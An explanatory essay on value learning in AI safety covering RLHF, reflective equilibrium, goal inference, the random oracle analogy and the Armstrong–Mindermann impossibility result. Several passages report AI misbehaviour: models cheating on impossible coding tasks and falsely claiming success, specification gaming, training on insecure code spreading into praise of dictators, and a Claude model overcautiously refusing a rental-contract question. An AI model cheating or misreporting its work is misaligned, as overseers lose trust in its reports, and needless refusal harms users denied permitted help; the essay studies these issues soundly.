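# Using false assumptions about human preferences to make progress on value learning

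## What value learning tries to learn, and why nobody has written it down

Value learning is a line of AI safety research that aims to build AI systems that work out what people want from evidence, instead of pursuing a goal that their designers wrote down in advance. The evidence may be what people do, which of two things they pick, or what they say when asked. An algorithm needs a formal statement to start from, but nobody has a formal definition of what people want. Researchers therefore often adopt a mathematical assumption about human preferences that they know is false, derive the algorithm that would be right if it were true, and then ask how much of the result still holds for real people.

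### Why designers do not write the goal themselves

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, doubts that we can specify a good goal by thinking hard and writing it down. In *What is ambitious value learning?* (2018), he argues that even small errors in a specification can lead to bad results, and he cites experience with "specification gaming", where a system satisfies the literal wording of its goal without achieving the intended purpose.

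Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, explain why such errors are hard to avoid. Values are entangled with facts. A rule that mentions gender works only as well as the system recognises gender, and Buolamwini and Gebru found commercial classifiers that erred on 1% of white men and up to 34% of black women. People also have sound intuitions that they haven't put into rules. Lambert, in *The Nature of Preferences*, a chapter of his book on training language models, prints two chatbots' poems about an optimistic goldfish and asks which is better. A reader will probably prefer one but struggle to write a rule that explains the choice, whereas anyone can look up who the president of the United States is.

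### Learning the goal instead

A *reward function* is a rule that assigns each situation or outcome a number, with higher numbers for better ones. A *policy* is a rule that specifies what the system does in each situation. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designers write the reward function, and training searches by trial and error for a policy that collects a lot of reward. This suits chess, where it is clear what counts as a win. In value learning, the system still searches for a policy, but it must also learn the reward function.

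*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a person's preferences from their behaviour by looking for a reward function that would explain it. For example, a commuter who takes the slower road along the river every morning presumably cares about something besides speed.

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare two outputs from the system and mark the better one. Software fits a reward function to those choices to predict which of two new outputs people would prefer, and further training adjusts the policy to score well on that function. According to Lambert, the method originated in domains where a reward function is hard to design. He also warns that papers on RLHF use "value" for both an estimate of future reward, as in reinforcement learning, and a moral or ethical principle, as in discussions of alignment, and don't always specify which.

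In the simplest approach to value learning, researchers ask people directly whether an action or a statement is better or worse, and train a model on the answers.

All this could serve a modest purpose, such as getting a machine to copy what a competent person does. The aim of the ambitious version in Shah's title is to learn a reward function that captures what people care about, so that a more capable system can serve them better than they could serve themselves. Copying a person's behaviour is not enough for that, because the copy would include the person's mistakes.

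One of the first commenters on Shah's post argued that learning a goal from data is another way of writing it down. People are inconsistent and many different goals fit the same actions, so somebody has to specify how to infer the goal from the actions, and that specification can be wrong just as a hand-written goal can. Shah replied that his next posts would make nearly the same points, and that he thought the ambitious version of value learning was difficult and probably the wrong thing to aim for. Learning from data still requires somebody to write down how people's behaviour relates to what they want, even if nobody has to write down what is good.

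### The target

Judging such a statement requires knowing what value learning is supposed to capture. Irving and Askell roughly define human values as whatever "causes people to choose one option over another", "suitably corrected by reflection", with allowance for differences between groups of people. That is the target of value learning in its most widely useful form. The correction is needed because the definition would otherwise count every impulse and slip as a value. Most of the difficulty is in deciding which corrections are suitable, which the definition leaves open.

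They split the problem of alignment (getting AI systems to do reliably what people want) into three subproblems:

1. find a satisfactory definition of human values;
2. gather data about human values in a way that fits the definition;
3. find machine learning algorithms that can learn from the data and generalise.

They say they are very uncertain about all three and leave the last to other papers. The order matters because, without a definition, nobody can check whether clicks or questionnaire answers are data about the right thing. They also focus mostly on the values of a single person, which they consider hard enough already.

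Irving and Askell give four reasons why the simplest approach, asking people what they value, falls short. People have biases in reasoning and ethical biases such as favouring their own group. Their quick answers tend to reflect fast, intuitive judgement, though some slow deliberation would be useful too. They may also lack the knowledge to answer. Judging whether a particular injury counts as medical malpractice, for instance, requires knowledge of medicine and law, and some questions need more kinds of expertise than any one person has. Finally, some questions are too big to think through, such as how to design the best transit system.

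The last reason is that what counts as correct may depend on the community. In a trust game, one player, the investor, gives money to another, the trustee, who decides how much to return. In one community, the right thing may be to return at least half. Asking earlier players how much a trustee *should* return could reveal this norm, but asking how much most trustees *do* return would not. Another community might have a different norm.

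### Reflective equilibrium

In all these cases, Irving and Askell hold that a right answer is a meaningful concept even when the person cannot supply it. It is the answer the person would give if they had access to all the knowledge in the world, as much time to think as they wanted, and someone to point out their biases in a way that helped them avoid those biases. Irving and Askell borrow a term from philosophy for this, *reflective equilibrium*.

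John Rawls introduced the term "reflective equilibrium" for a method in moral and political philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it as the mutual adjustment of principles and judgements in the light of argument and theory. Suppose someone believes that one should always save the largest number of lives, and also that it is wrong to push a man off a bridge to save five others. These beliefs conflict, so the person must either qualify the principle or abandon the judgement about the bridge. They then test the result against further cases and the arguments of people who disagree, and keep adjusting until their principles and judgements agree.

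This describes an end state and tells a programmer very little. In its pure form, the method requires a person to consider every plausible principle and every relevant argument for it. The encyclopedia calls this "impossibly demanding", and Rawls doubted that anyone could do it. The method could still serve as a *definition*. Shah, for example, explicitly allows hopelessly impractical schemes when the task is only to define the behaviour one wants.

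A worse problem is that the method may have no single end point. Two people can follow it faithfully and still disagree, and one person can reach different conclusions depending on where they start and how the reflection goes. Rawls acknowledged this and set it aside. T. M. Scanlon, a later defender of the method, thinks that two equally well justified end points are an argument for pluralism rather than a flaw in the method. An engineer who has to give a machine one reward function has more reason to worry about this than a philosopher does. The discussion under Shah's post raised the same problem, noting that a person who hears moral argument A but never B may end up with different life goals from one who hears B but never A. Shah thought this was broadly correct.

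Irving and Askell also think it is unclear whether reflective equilibrium is a well-defined concept for humans, and they quote Sugden's warning against picturing a person as a perfectly rational agent inside an error-prone psychological shell. If there is no such agent, removing the errors won't uncover one. Their partial solution is that an aligned system doesn't need to know every answer. Where people would still disagree after reflection, it can choose an action that is reasonable either way, or wait while they deliberate further. They admit that waiting doesn't help when a decision is urgent, such as when a driver's brakes have failed.

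Philosophers have also tried to make the method exact. In *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) complain that even the most elaborate accounts give no rules for choosing principles and lean on metaphors such as coherence. Their version runs on a computer. It starts with a fixed list of sentences about a topic and the logical relations among them. A simulated thinker accepts some of the sentences as commitments and adopts a few as a theory. The score is higher when the theory agrees with the commitments, when it derives a lot from few principles, and when the commitments stay close to where they began. The program revises the theory, then the commitments, then the theory again, until nothing changes. Beisbart and colleagues prove that it always stops.

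It stops because the modellers supply every sentence in advance, so the thinker can never meet a consideration that isn't on the list. They also choose the weights that determine how much keeping old convictions matters relative to having a tidy theory. Beisbart and colleagues fairly call the model a "simplified surrogate". It shows that the idea can be stated consistently, but not which sentences or weights are right for an actual person.

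### How the field manages without a definition

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) report in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* that most researchers who write about aligning AI with human values do not say what values are. They started with four heavily cited papers on training AI systems to be helpful and follow human wishes, and gathered 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them. They kept the 94 that do more than mention value alignment in passing. Two members of their team read each paper and answered 13 questions about it, such as whether it defines or describes value, whether it treats values as preferences or as principles, and whether it specifies whose values it means.

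By one count, 79% of the papers reviewed neither define nor describe values. 82% use preferences as a stand-in for values, and 91% do not name a specific group of people whose values the system should follow.

The headline figure is less reliable than it looks. Annotators agreed 75.1% of the time on whether a paper defines value, but their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was low at 0.221, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. The paper puts overall agreement at around 85%, yet the figures it lists for each question average about 70%. The choice of starting papers also matters, because three of the four have human preferences or human feedback in their titles, and papers that cite them were always likely to rely on preferences. Smart and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their finding that 87% of the papers use some form of utility maximisation, which is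 unsurprising because RLHF works that way.

The direction is still plausible, and some of the researchers are open about what it leaves out. Ouyang and colleagues, whose 2022 paper on instruction-following models was one of the four starting points, wrote that their procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their own labellers and researchers, and not to any broader notion of human values. Burns and colleagues (2023) went further and argued that researchers can align a superhuman research model well enough to avoid catastrophe without first solving the philosophical question of what human values are. They may be right, but their argument relies on a rough approximation of human values being good enough, and assessing that requires knowing how rough the approximation is.

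### Two news items

Suppose a system recommends either A, a sensational item, or B, an informative one, to a person. The person clicks A more often but, on reflection, values B more.

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) starts with a bowl of potato chips at a party. A guest empties the bowl almost without noticing, and the host must decide whether to refill it. The guest may love chips, or may be hoping the host will put the bowl somewhere else. The eating looks the same either way, so a well-meaning host who takes it as proof of enjoyment can make things worse. In the paper's mathematical model, a platform that aims only to improve its users' welfare makes them worse off in the same way, because it assumes that people choose what they want.

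Most real recommenders optimise some form of engagement at their core but also use many other signals, according to *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022). Engagement is still ambiguous evidence of what people value. People may reply to a post because it made them angry, or click on it to find out what it is, as Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) point out in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*.

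*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) reports interviews with 20 college-age Americans who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. The researchers deliberately excluded recruits who did not show this conflict, so the study describes how people experience it but not how common people like the one in the example are. When participants put together a feed for an imaginary user, they chose better sources than an engagement-driven feed did but kept some entertaining material, so their reflective preference was not for B alone.

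*When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) has a larger sample, 698 users of a news recommender. For 77% of them, the category they clicked most was among their stated interests. But on average, only about 23% of the categories that users either clicked or stated were in both lists. These figures don't show whether the clicks outside the stated interests were lapses or just curiosity. The stated interests were also only boxes ticked in a profile, which takes little reflection.

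Saying that the person *really* wants B is therefore already a decision. Kleinberg and colleagues openly acknowledge that one could describe the person as having two inconsistent sets of preferences, one impulsive and one thoughtful, and that they choose to treat the thoughtful set as the actual preferences. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used to Enhance the Digital Public Sphere* (2024) makes a similar choice when it contrasts revealed preferences with "considered" ones, the choices people would make with adequate information, more options and enough self-control. Irving and Askell's definition also does this by appealing to reflection.

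An algorithm that treats clicks as accurate evidence of preference will give A the higher reward. An algorithm that asks the person to compare A and B may get either answer, depending on whether it asks while they are scrolling or after they have thought about it. Both procedures are easy to specify exactly. But the designers want the ranking this person would settle on after enough of the right kind of reflection, and they can describe "enough" and "the right kind" but have no formula for them.

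## Why researchers start from statements they know are false

Researchers cannot implement "enough reflection of the right kind" in an algorithm, so they replace it with something simpler. They might assume that a person has one fixed reward function and picks the better option except for occasional random mistakes. Nobody thinks this accurately describes a party guest with a bowl of chips. A *too-strong assumption* is a formal statement like this one that claims more about people than is true.

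Researchers use assumptions they know are false in two ways. One is to assume they have far more than they ever could, such as unlimited data, to see which difficulty remains. This does little harm, since a problem that stays hard with unlimited data won't get easier with less. The other is to assume that human preferences have a certain structure, derive the algorithm that would be best if they did, and compare it with rival algorithms. This is riskier because the false assumption can become part of the algorithm.

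### The easy goal inference problem

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, examined a clear example of a plan that assumes too much. The plan, which he finds promising, is to build a system that observes what the user says and does, infers their preferences, and tries to make the world better by those preferences, asking clarifying questions along the way. Researchers can start building such systems now, but the plan rests on what he calls an optimistic assumption, that one can model a person as an imperfect rational agent and extract the real values it imperfectly pursues.

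To look at that assumption alone, Christiano removes the other obstacles a real system would face, which are limited computing power and a small sample of the person's behaviour. In the *easy goal inference problem*, the system has unlimited computing power and the person's complete policy, a lookup table of what the person would do after any sequence of observations. The system must find "any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation" to what the person wants. Christiano thinks this problem is wide open, and that it stays very hard even when the person makes simple decisions in a toy universe.

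A reader might click on the sensational item A but, on reflection, value the informative item B. In one row of the table, the reader is scrolling at midnight and clicks A. In another, someone asks after an hour's thought, and the reader picks B. In a third, a friend has just argued that following grim news all day helps nobody, and the reader deliberately picks A. None of these rows, or the countless others, is labelled as what the reader wants, so somebody has to decide which are evidence of a preference and which are slips. A proof shows that behaviour alone cannot determine preferences.

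Telling the system to trust the rows in which the reader has reflected longest may not give one answer, because there are many such rows and they may disagree, just as reflective equilibrium may have no single end point. A commenter on Christiano's post proposed that when preferences are undefined, the system could protect the person's agency, even if it then satisfies their preferences less well. This may be a sensible rule, but the system's designers would have chosen it themselves rather than found it in the table.

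Christiano's main point is that making the model more accurate, the usual remedy in machine learning, is not enough for ambitious value learning. A perfectly accurate model of a person would only reproduce that person's behaviour, including the mistakes, and ambitious value learning has to improve on that. To do so, the system needs a model of the mistakes, which determines which parts of the behaviour to keep and which to discard. Ordinary training can't supply one because it rewards accurate prediction, and two models can predict every choice equally well while differing on which choices reflect the person's aims and which are errors.

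The error models in use when Christiano wrote were very simple. Some added random noise to observations of an expert's actions, and others assumed that people choose randomly but favour better actions. Christiano objects that human decisions come from a messy mix of interacting processes that evolution shaped. A principled answer to what the brain optimises would most likely be "reproductive success", which nobody wants a machine to pursue on their behalf. He doubts that a full account of human imperfection would be any easier to write than a full account of human behaviour.

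He does allow that simple error models are good enough in narrow domains. A system that learns to drive from one place to another can treat the driver as roughly rational, with some noise. Such models are not enough for designing a city or setting policy, because the consequences spread beyond any simple domain and nobody has a short description of the errors people make.

Christiano's assumptions rule out scarce data, slow hardware and poor prediction as explanations of why value learning is hard. He expected ordinary progress in AI to bring good prediction of human behaviour anyway, so he asked what would still be missing. His answer is a way to separate people's aims from their mistakes. The word "reasonable" in his problem leaves the standard of success open. He also admits that cognitive scientists might eventually conclude that the question was not well defined, and he has no answer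 for that case.

### Assuming a structure to get an algorithm

Researchers who need a working method can't stop at the missing piece. They fill it with a guess, and a small invented example shows what they get from doing so. Suppose that a person has a fixed preference between two news items and reports it correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors. One algorithm asks once. A rival asks three times and takes the majority answer, which is correct with probability

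0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896.

Under the assumption, asking three times is better, and anyone can check the calculation.

Now suppose the person is tired and picks A 80% of the time, although they would choose B on reflection. Asking once gives the right answer 20% of the time, and the majority of three gives it only about 10% of the time, so asking once is now the better algorithm. If the person's mood makes all three answers the same, the two algorithms do equally well and the extra questions are wasted.

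Most of the ways in which the assumption was false don't affect the result. Nobody is right exactly 80% of the time, but taking the majority answer also works at 70% or 95%. The ranking depends on the errors being independent and the person being right more often than wrong. A false assumption is useful when it lets researchers find out which of its parts the result depends on, because those are the parts to test on people. Debate, a training method in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, came from the same kind of reasoning.

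### A precedent in cryptography

For decades, cryptographers have proved results using an assumption they know is false. Many of their protocols use a hash function, a public program that turns any message into a short, scrambled-looking string. Designers want to prove that no attacker can forge a signature or read a secret, but proving much about a particular hash function is very hard. In the *random oracle model*, they pretend that the hash function is a black box that anyone can use, which returns a fresh random string for each new input and the same string whenever an input is repeated. No real program behaves like this, because a hash function is a short piece of code whose output follows entirely from its input.

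The false assumption makes proofs possible, and some of the resulting designs have worked well in practice. For example, the signature scheme RSA-PSS has a proof that relies on the assumption, and TLS 1.3, which secures web connections, uses the scheme for signatures with RSA keys.

The method also has a proven limit. Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi (2000), in *The Random Oracle Methodology, Revisited*, showed that there are signature and encryption schemes that are secure in the model and insecure with every real hash function. The idea behind the construction is easy to follow. Take a sound signature scheme and add one odd rule: treat each incoming message as a program, run it on its own text, and reveal the secret key if the output equals the hash of the message. If the hash comes from a random box, an attacker has practically no chance of finding such a message, since nothing about the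 program predicts what the box will answer. If the hash comes from real code, the attacker submits that code as the message. Its output is then the hash, and the scheme gives up the key. (The full proof needs extra machinery to keep the running time under control.)

Canetti and colleagues refuted many cryptographers' belief that a proof in the model at least rules out structural flaws in a scheme. But no engineer would add the odd rule, and cryptographers kept using the model. A proof in it doesn't guarantee that a scheme is secure with a real hash function, but it is good evidence against the ordinary ways in which a design fails. A design that fails even with an ideal hash function is usually not worth building.

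Value learning is in a worse position than cryptography in two respects. First, cryptographers can read the code that the random box stands in for, and attackers have spent decades trying to break the deployed schemes, but nobody can directly observe what a person wants and compare it with the formal model. Second, the known counterexample in cryptography is contrived, whereas people violate the assumption that they have fixed preferences and make occasional random mistakes in ordinary activities such as browsing a news feed.

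### Irving's version of the strategy

Geoffrey Irving, who wrote *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* with Amanda Askell, has described in two interviews how he works without a finished definition of human values. In a 2024 episode of the Clearer Thinking podcast, *How can AIs know what we want if we don't even know?*, he starts from the common-sense idea that an AI system should do what humans want. Irving, then at Google DeepMind, calls this idea vague and sees alignment as the task of working out which formal and informal methods to use on it.

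Much of the informal part is choosing which tasks to give the machine. Irving would pick tasks where doing a good job leads to good results, and where people understand good behaviour clearly enough to define it approximately. He doesn't expect a precise definition, but hopes there is enough room for error that an imprecise one will do. This is why he prefers assistants to systems that act alone. If someone wants to open a bank account, an assistant can list the steps it would take and let the person approve them. To do this, it needs to know much less about the person's values than a system that runs their affairs.

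The podcast's host, Spencer Greenberg, asked what such an assistant should do for the Unabomber. Irving conceded that it can't simply obey its user. He would combine the user's verdict with other people's, which requires some knowledge of human values but not a full account of them. In the 2019 essay, he and Askell used reflective equilibrium to define a right answer. In 2024, he said that people should go a little way towards it and then stop, because long chains of reasoning lead them into areas where their intuitions are worse and errors are harder to catch. The definition can keep the idealised end point while the training procedure relies only on the first few steps of reflection.

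By 2026, Irving had co-founded Resolution, a non-profit that works on aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He told the podcast 80,000 Hours that all the available evidence comes from systems below that level, so researchers have to simulate the future. AI companies do this by experimenting on their most advanced models. Researchers can also design a small experiment that reproduces an obstacle they expect later. The remaining option is theory, which means writing down a mathematical model of the future situation and reasoning about it.

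Irving's example is a toy model of an AI system with a large stock of superhuman heuristics. A theorist can try to prove that a given way of supervising that system would still work. According to Irving, nobody can currently prove this for any of the methods in use. He hopes to give AI companies a description of a specific obstacle, one algorithm that overcomes it and another that fails, with a proof or a small experiment to support each result. The companies would still have to tune the better algorithm and try it at scale. Toy models used this way help researchers choose among a very large number of possible algorithms, but they don't show that any of them is safe.

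One aim in Resolution's founding post is to prove *asymptotic guarantees*, theorems showing that a training method reduces the chance of unsafe behaviour to a tolerable level given enough training time, data and similar quantities. Theorists have proved such results for some reinforcement learning algorithms but not for neural networks, and the founders don't plan to prove them for neural networks. They will make assumptions about the training process, prove the theorem under those assumptions, and then try to make actual training as close as possible to what the theorem describes.

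Researchers can change the practice to fit the theory when the assumption is about software. This is harder when the assumption is about people, although researchers can choose, train and instruct the people who judge. The founders accept that the theorems' conditions may not strictly hold. They call their own theories and proofs "toy", and say that experiments could add confidence even after a formal proof. The random oracle model supports claims of about this strength.

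### Are proofs easier to automate?

Theory has a reputation for being slow, and Irving expects superintelligence within a few years. He responds that AI systems can do much of the work, and that theory may be easier to automate than experiments. A proof is either correct or not, so it gives a clear signal for training AI systems and sorting their output. Resolution's founders claim that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments" for deciding which automated research is promising. They point to recent mathematical work by AI models, including the refutation of the Erdős unit distance conjecture.

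The same founders remark that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. This limits the argument a good deal, because automation speeds up deriving consequences from assumptions, while the trouble in value learning is mostly with the assumptions. Checking a proof by machine doesn't show whether real people are enough like the people in the theorem.

Irving also co-authored the most direct warning on this subject. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that AI systems could produce a convincing but badly wrong case for the safety of their successors, even if none of them is trying to sabotage the research. They distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what a research paper implies. Experts can verify success on crisp tasks, but fuzzy tasks lack clear criteria, and people's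 judgement is systematically flawed on some of them.

Training on human approval makes this worse, because the errors that survive are the ones reviewers fail to notice. Bowkis and colleagues cite AI-written proofs that look compelling but are false, so even crisp work needs careful checking. They also cite developers' tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. Those tasks are designed to provoke such behaviour, so the figures don't measure the error rate of ordinary research. The paper makes an argument about what could go wrong and doesn't estimate how often it would.

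For theorists, the most useful point made by Bowkis and colleagues is that many pieces of evidence can share one weakness. Ten papers suggesting that a new AI system is safe are much stronger evidence than one if they are independent, but they may all be wrong together if they rely on the same unproven account of how AI systems work. The same applies to theorems about human judges. An AI system could correctly prove that ten methods of supervision work, and all ten could still fail because each proof assumed that people's errors are independent. In most sciences, later work would expose the shared mistake. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that alignment researchers can count on this, since an over-optimistic assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous system before the mistake is found.

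### Does mathematics force worse assumptions?

Some critics of theoretical safety guarantees think the false assumptions start with the decision to use mathematics. Someone working informally can assume that it is safe to let a person think for a day, meaning roughly that nothing terrible will result. That assumption is vague but quite possibly true. A theorist has to assume something exact, such as a fixed limit on how fast a function can change, which is probably false of anything as complicated as a person in the world. Insisting on mathematics therefore leaves fewer assumptions among which to find a true one.

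The critics give the example of an engineer who assumes that the load on a bridge will never exceed a certain value and proves that the bridge will stand. The bridge falls because small forces arrive in rhythm and make it resonate. The proof was valid, but the engineer had not thought of resonance when setting the limit.

Defenders of theory draw the opposite lesson from the bridge. Resonance follows from the equations of motion, so an engineer can discover it by working from those equations, without having thought of it beforehand. They add that trial and error is too risky when a project is new and the stakes are high. Engineers test a spacecraft's parts on Earth, for example, but they need theory to predict from those tests how the parts will behave on Mars.

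Mathematics does not strictly exclude the informal assumption either. A theorist can represent "what this person would conclude after a day" as a function, assume that the function is safe, and assume that a certain kind of neural network can learn it accurately. The theorist can then try to prove that the trained network is safe. The critics reply that they would expect to find the assumption about the network implausible, and they have a point, since this approach only shifts the doubt to that assumption.

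They are right about guarantees. A proof of safety is only as credible as its least plausible assumption, and this applies to Resolution's asymptotic guarantees as much as to the bridge. The complaint is much weaker against theory that looks for obstacles, because a method of supervision that fails with an idealised judge who never tires or lies is unlikely to work with a real one.

### Are preferences the right thing to approximate?

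A false assumption is only worth having if it is a simplified version of something real. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, doubt that preferences meet this condition. They attack a cluster of four views that they call preferentist:

1. People's behaviour is, approximately, the maximisation of preferences that a reward function can represent.
2. To be rational is to maximise expected utility, and designers should build and analyse AI systems by that standard.
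3. An AI system that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences.
4. An AI system that serves many people should satisfy their preferences added together.

They answer the claim about behaviour by arguing that people construct preferences from reasons and values, so the preferences aren't basic. Someone choosing between a career and a life near their parents may have no exchange rate between the two, but a reward function has to assign each option a number, which implies one. They answer the claim about serving one person by pointing out that preferences change. When people change their minds because they have learned something, a system can aim for the better-informed preference. When people's preferences drift, adapt to bad circumstances or change because they deliberately take up a new way of life, neither the old nor the new preference is better informed, and the choice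 between them has to rest on something other than preference.

Tan and colleagues would replace preferences with standards suited to a role. An AI system that does one job should meet the standards for that job, and a general assistant should meet the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't presume to know what a person wants. When the person faces a hard choice, it helps them decide without pretending that one option is best. It lets people's values grow without manipulating them, and it may refuse to harm others. Everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate these standards, because no neutral list of them exists.

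The proposal resembles Irving's preference for assistants and fits current practice better than the usual description does. People who compare chatbot answers for RLHF are usually told to choose the more helpful or truthful answer, not the one they would enjoy. Tan and colleagues conclude that such training already aims at standards for a role, and that the recorded choices are data about those standards.

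Changing the target to helpfulness doesn't remove the need for a formal statement about people's errors. The system has to learn what "helpful" means from the verdicts of people who are sometimes careless, biased or unqualified to judge, and someone still has to assume how those verdicts relate to the standard. The three-question example applies just as well when the person is judging helpfulness.

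Tan and colleagues also accept reward functions for limited systems in settings where people readily trade one value off against another, such as buying groceries, planning a trip or solving mathematics homework. For the recommender with the two news items, a reward function might work reasonably well for one evening's reading but poorly as a guide to what this person should read over ten years. Their objection is strongest against ambitious value learning, where they share Christiano's doubts about extending simple models beyond narrow domains.

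### Written principles instead of formal models

The most practical objection is that language models have made this approach unnecessary. They have learned from an enormous amount of human writing about what is kind, fair or dangerous. If they have already learned what people value, a company can write its principles in plain language and train the model to follow them, without a formula for human preferences.

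Companies do this now. In constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a model uses written principles to criticise and revise its own answers, then trains on the revisions. One of Anthropic's published principles is to choose the response that most encourages "freedom, equality and a sense of brotherhood". According to Irving in 2026, Anthropic relies mostly on general explanations of good character plus a few hard rules, while OpenAI uses many more rules and puts more weight on deferring to people.

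Irving mentions work by OpenAI in which training a model on a range of good behaviour also improved its behaviour in cases outside the training data. Bad behaviour can spread too. Researchers who trained a model to write code with security flaws found that it began to praise dictators. Models seem to have learned from human writing that some traits go together. This helps a company whose training encourages good behaviour, but it can also turn a small fault in training into a much larger one.

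Tan and colleagues doubted that language models could reliably reason about what people ought to do, citing studies from 2022 and 2023 in which strong models struggled to match human judgements on subtle moral questions. Models have improved so much since then that these studies are weak evidence about current models. Another argument by Tan and colleagues is less dated. Without a theory of good moral reasoning, people can check a model's reasoning only by comparing it with human judgements, which are often fallible. That may be enough for everyday questions, but people have little to compare the model's answer with when a question is far from past human experience.

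Written rules also leave more open than they seem to. Sparrow, a dialogue system that Irving's team built at DeepMind, had a rule against pretending to be a doctor. Explaining what a white blood cell is counts as harmless biology, but the line between biology and medical advice is blurred. Irving suggested in 2024 that doctors and ethicists could work out where the line lies and write it down for the people who rate the system's answers. He sees rules largely as instructions that let a small amount of careful thought guide those raters' many quick judgements. On that view, raters use written principles to know what to judge, and researchers still need a formal model to work out how far to trust the judgements.

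Irving's deeper worry is that training on good behaviour may not carry over to systems far beyond human ability. By his account, he and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, disagreed about this in 2018 or 2019, when Amodei expected good behaviour to generalise as models grew. Irving's evidence is anecdotal. His team's Sparrow model avoided racist remarks when it answered factual questions, but it readily wrote racist poems after the team also trained it on poetry. More recently, a Claude model refused to help him with his rental contract because it mistook the question for a cyberattack.

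Tom Reed, who interviewed Irving for 80,000 Hours, suggested that more capable models will generalise better, and Irving partly agreed. Sparrow dates from about 2022, and the refusal over the contract looks more like an overcautious safeguard than a failure to understand what tenants want. Neither example shows that written principles will fail in more capable models. But the successes of written principles come from systems whose work people could still mostly judge, so they don't settle the question either. Irving wants toy models to help provide the missing evidence.

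## Choosing a formal model of how people choose

An algorithm that learns what people want from what they do needs a *choice model*, a formal statement of how a person's choices depend on their reward function. Every choice model in use is false to some degree. Researchers still have to pick one, because recording more behaviour can't determine which is right. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy* (2018) that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function under some choice model.

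### Many explanations for the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person into two parts. One is the reward function, R. The other is a *planner*, p, which covers everything that turns wants into actions, including skill, foresight, bad habits and biases. Applying the planner to the reward function gives the person's policy, π:

p(R) = π

A learning algorithm is given only the complete policy π, as in Christiano's easy goal inference problem, and has to infer p and R from it.

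For any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. One such planner outputs that policy whatever reward function it is given, which proves the theorem. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

Other planners that look less like a cheat do just as well. As a simple example, the reader might click the sensational item A every time, despite valuing the informative item B more on reflection.

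| Explanation | Reward for A | Reward for B | How the planner picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational and likes A | 1 | 0 | Highest reward |
| Anti-rational and dislikes A | −1 | 0 | Lowest reward |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | A, whatever the rewards |
| Values B but gives in to sensation | 0 | 1 | The more sensational item |

All four explanations predict A every time. The last one is true of this reader, but nothing in the clicks favours it.

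The rational and anti-rational explanations predict the same behaviour. A commenter on *Future directions for ambitious value learning*, a survey of ways around the theorem, doubted that there was any relevant difference between two people running businesses, one maximising profit and the other "anti-optimising" for negative profit. But the difference matters once a machine takes the reward function, discards the planner and pursues the reward competently. A recommender that accepts the first row of the table shows the reader more of A, while one that accepts the second row hides it. If the recommender picks the wrong explanation, the loss can be at least half as large as the worst possible.

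Asking the reader doesn't solve the problem, because the policy includes what people say. Someone still has to assume that "I'd rather have read B" reflects the reader's preferences better than the click does.

### Why the simplest explanation is not the right one

When many hypotheses fit the data, machine learning researchers usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show why this doesn't work here, most fully in the conference version from later that year, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function.

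Any explanation that fits must reproduce the policy, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. The absurd explanations come very close to that limit. Given a program for the policy, the "rational" explanation needs only a few more lines to assign a reward of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, then choose the action with the highest reward. The anti-rational explanation adds two minus signs, and the indifferent one sets every reward to zero.

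An explanation that people would find reasonable has to contain much more detail than an absurd one. In one well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable planner would have to include the size of that effect for each product and person, and similar details for every other bias. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that a preference for simplicity favours the absurd explanations.

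They can't fully prove this last step. Program length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the reasonable explanation is a single symbol, so they consider only languages in which basic operations, such as negating a number or finding a maximum, are short. They also only conjecture that reasonable explanations are long, because nobody can define "reasonable" formally. But their result about opposites doesn't depend on this conjecture. Whatever the true planner and reward function are, reversing both gives the same behaviour and adds only two minus signs to the program, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from the exact opposite.

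### Normative assumptions

Yet people work out what others want all the time, and they often agree about it. Mindermann and Armstrong infer from this that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation. A *normative assumption* is one that lets an algorithm favour one pair of planner and reward function over another that produces the same behaviour. Observations can't support such an assumption, because both pairs predict the same ones.

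Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of someone at a spelling bee who says a wrong letter, swears, calls themselves an idiot, goes red and looks at their feet. Any onlooker would conclude that this person wanted to spell the word correctly, but formally the behaviour fits just as well with wanting to fail and be embarrassed. An algorithm can rule out the second explanation only if its designers tell it to treat signs of shame and regret as evidence about the reward function. The designers should also avoid making the reduction of shame the goal itself, because a machine with that goal might keep people out of spelling bees.

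Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, compare normative assumptions to the labels in semi-supervised learning, where an algorithm learns from a lot of unlabelled data and a few labelled examples. One such assumption might be that a red-faced person shouting insults is probably angry, and that this is bad. Another might be that moral values take priority over tastes. They think a full list would be prohibitively complex to write by hand.

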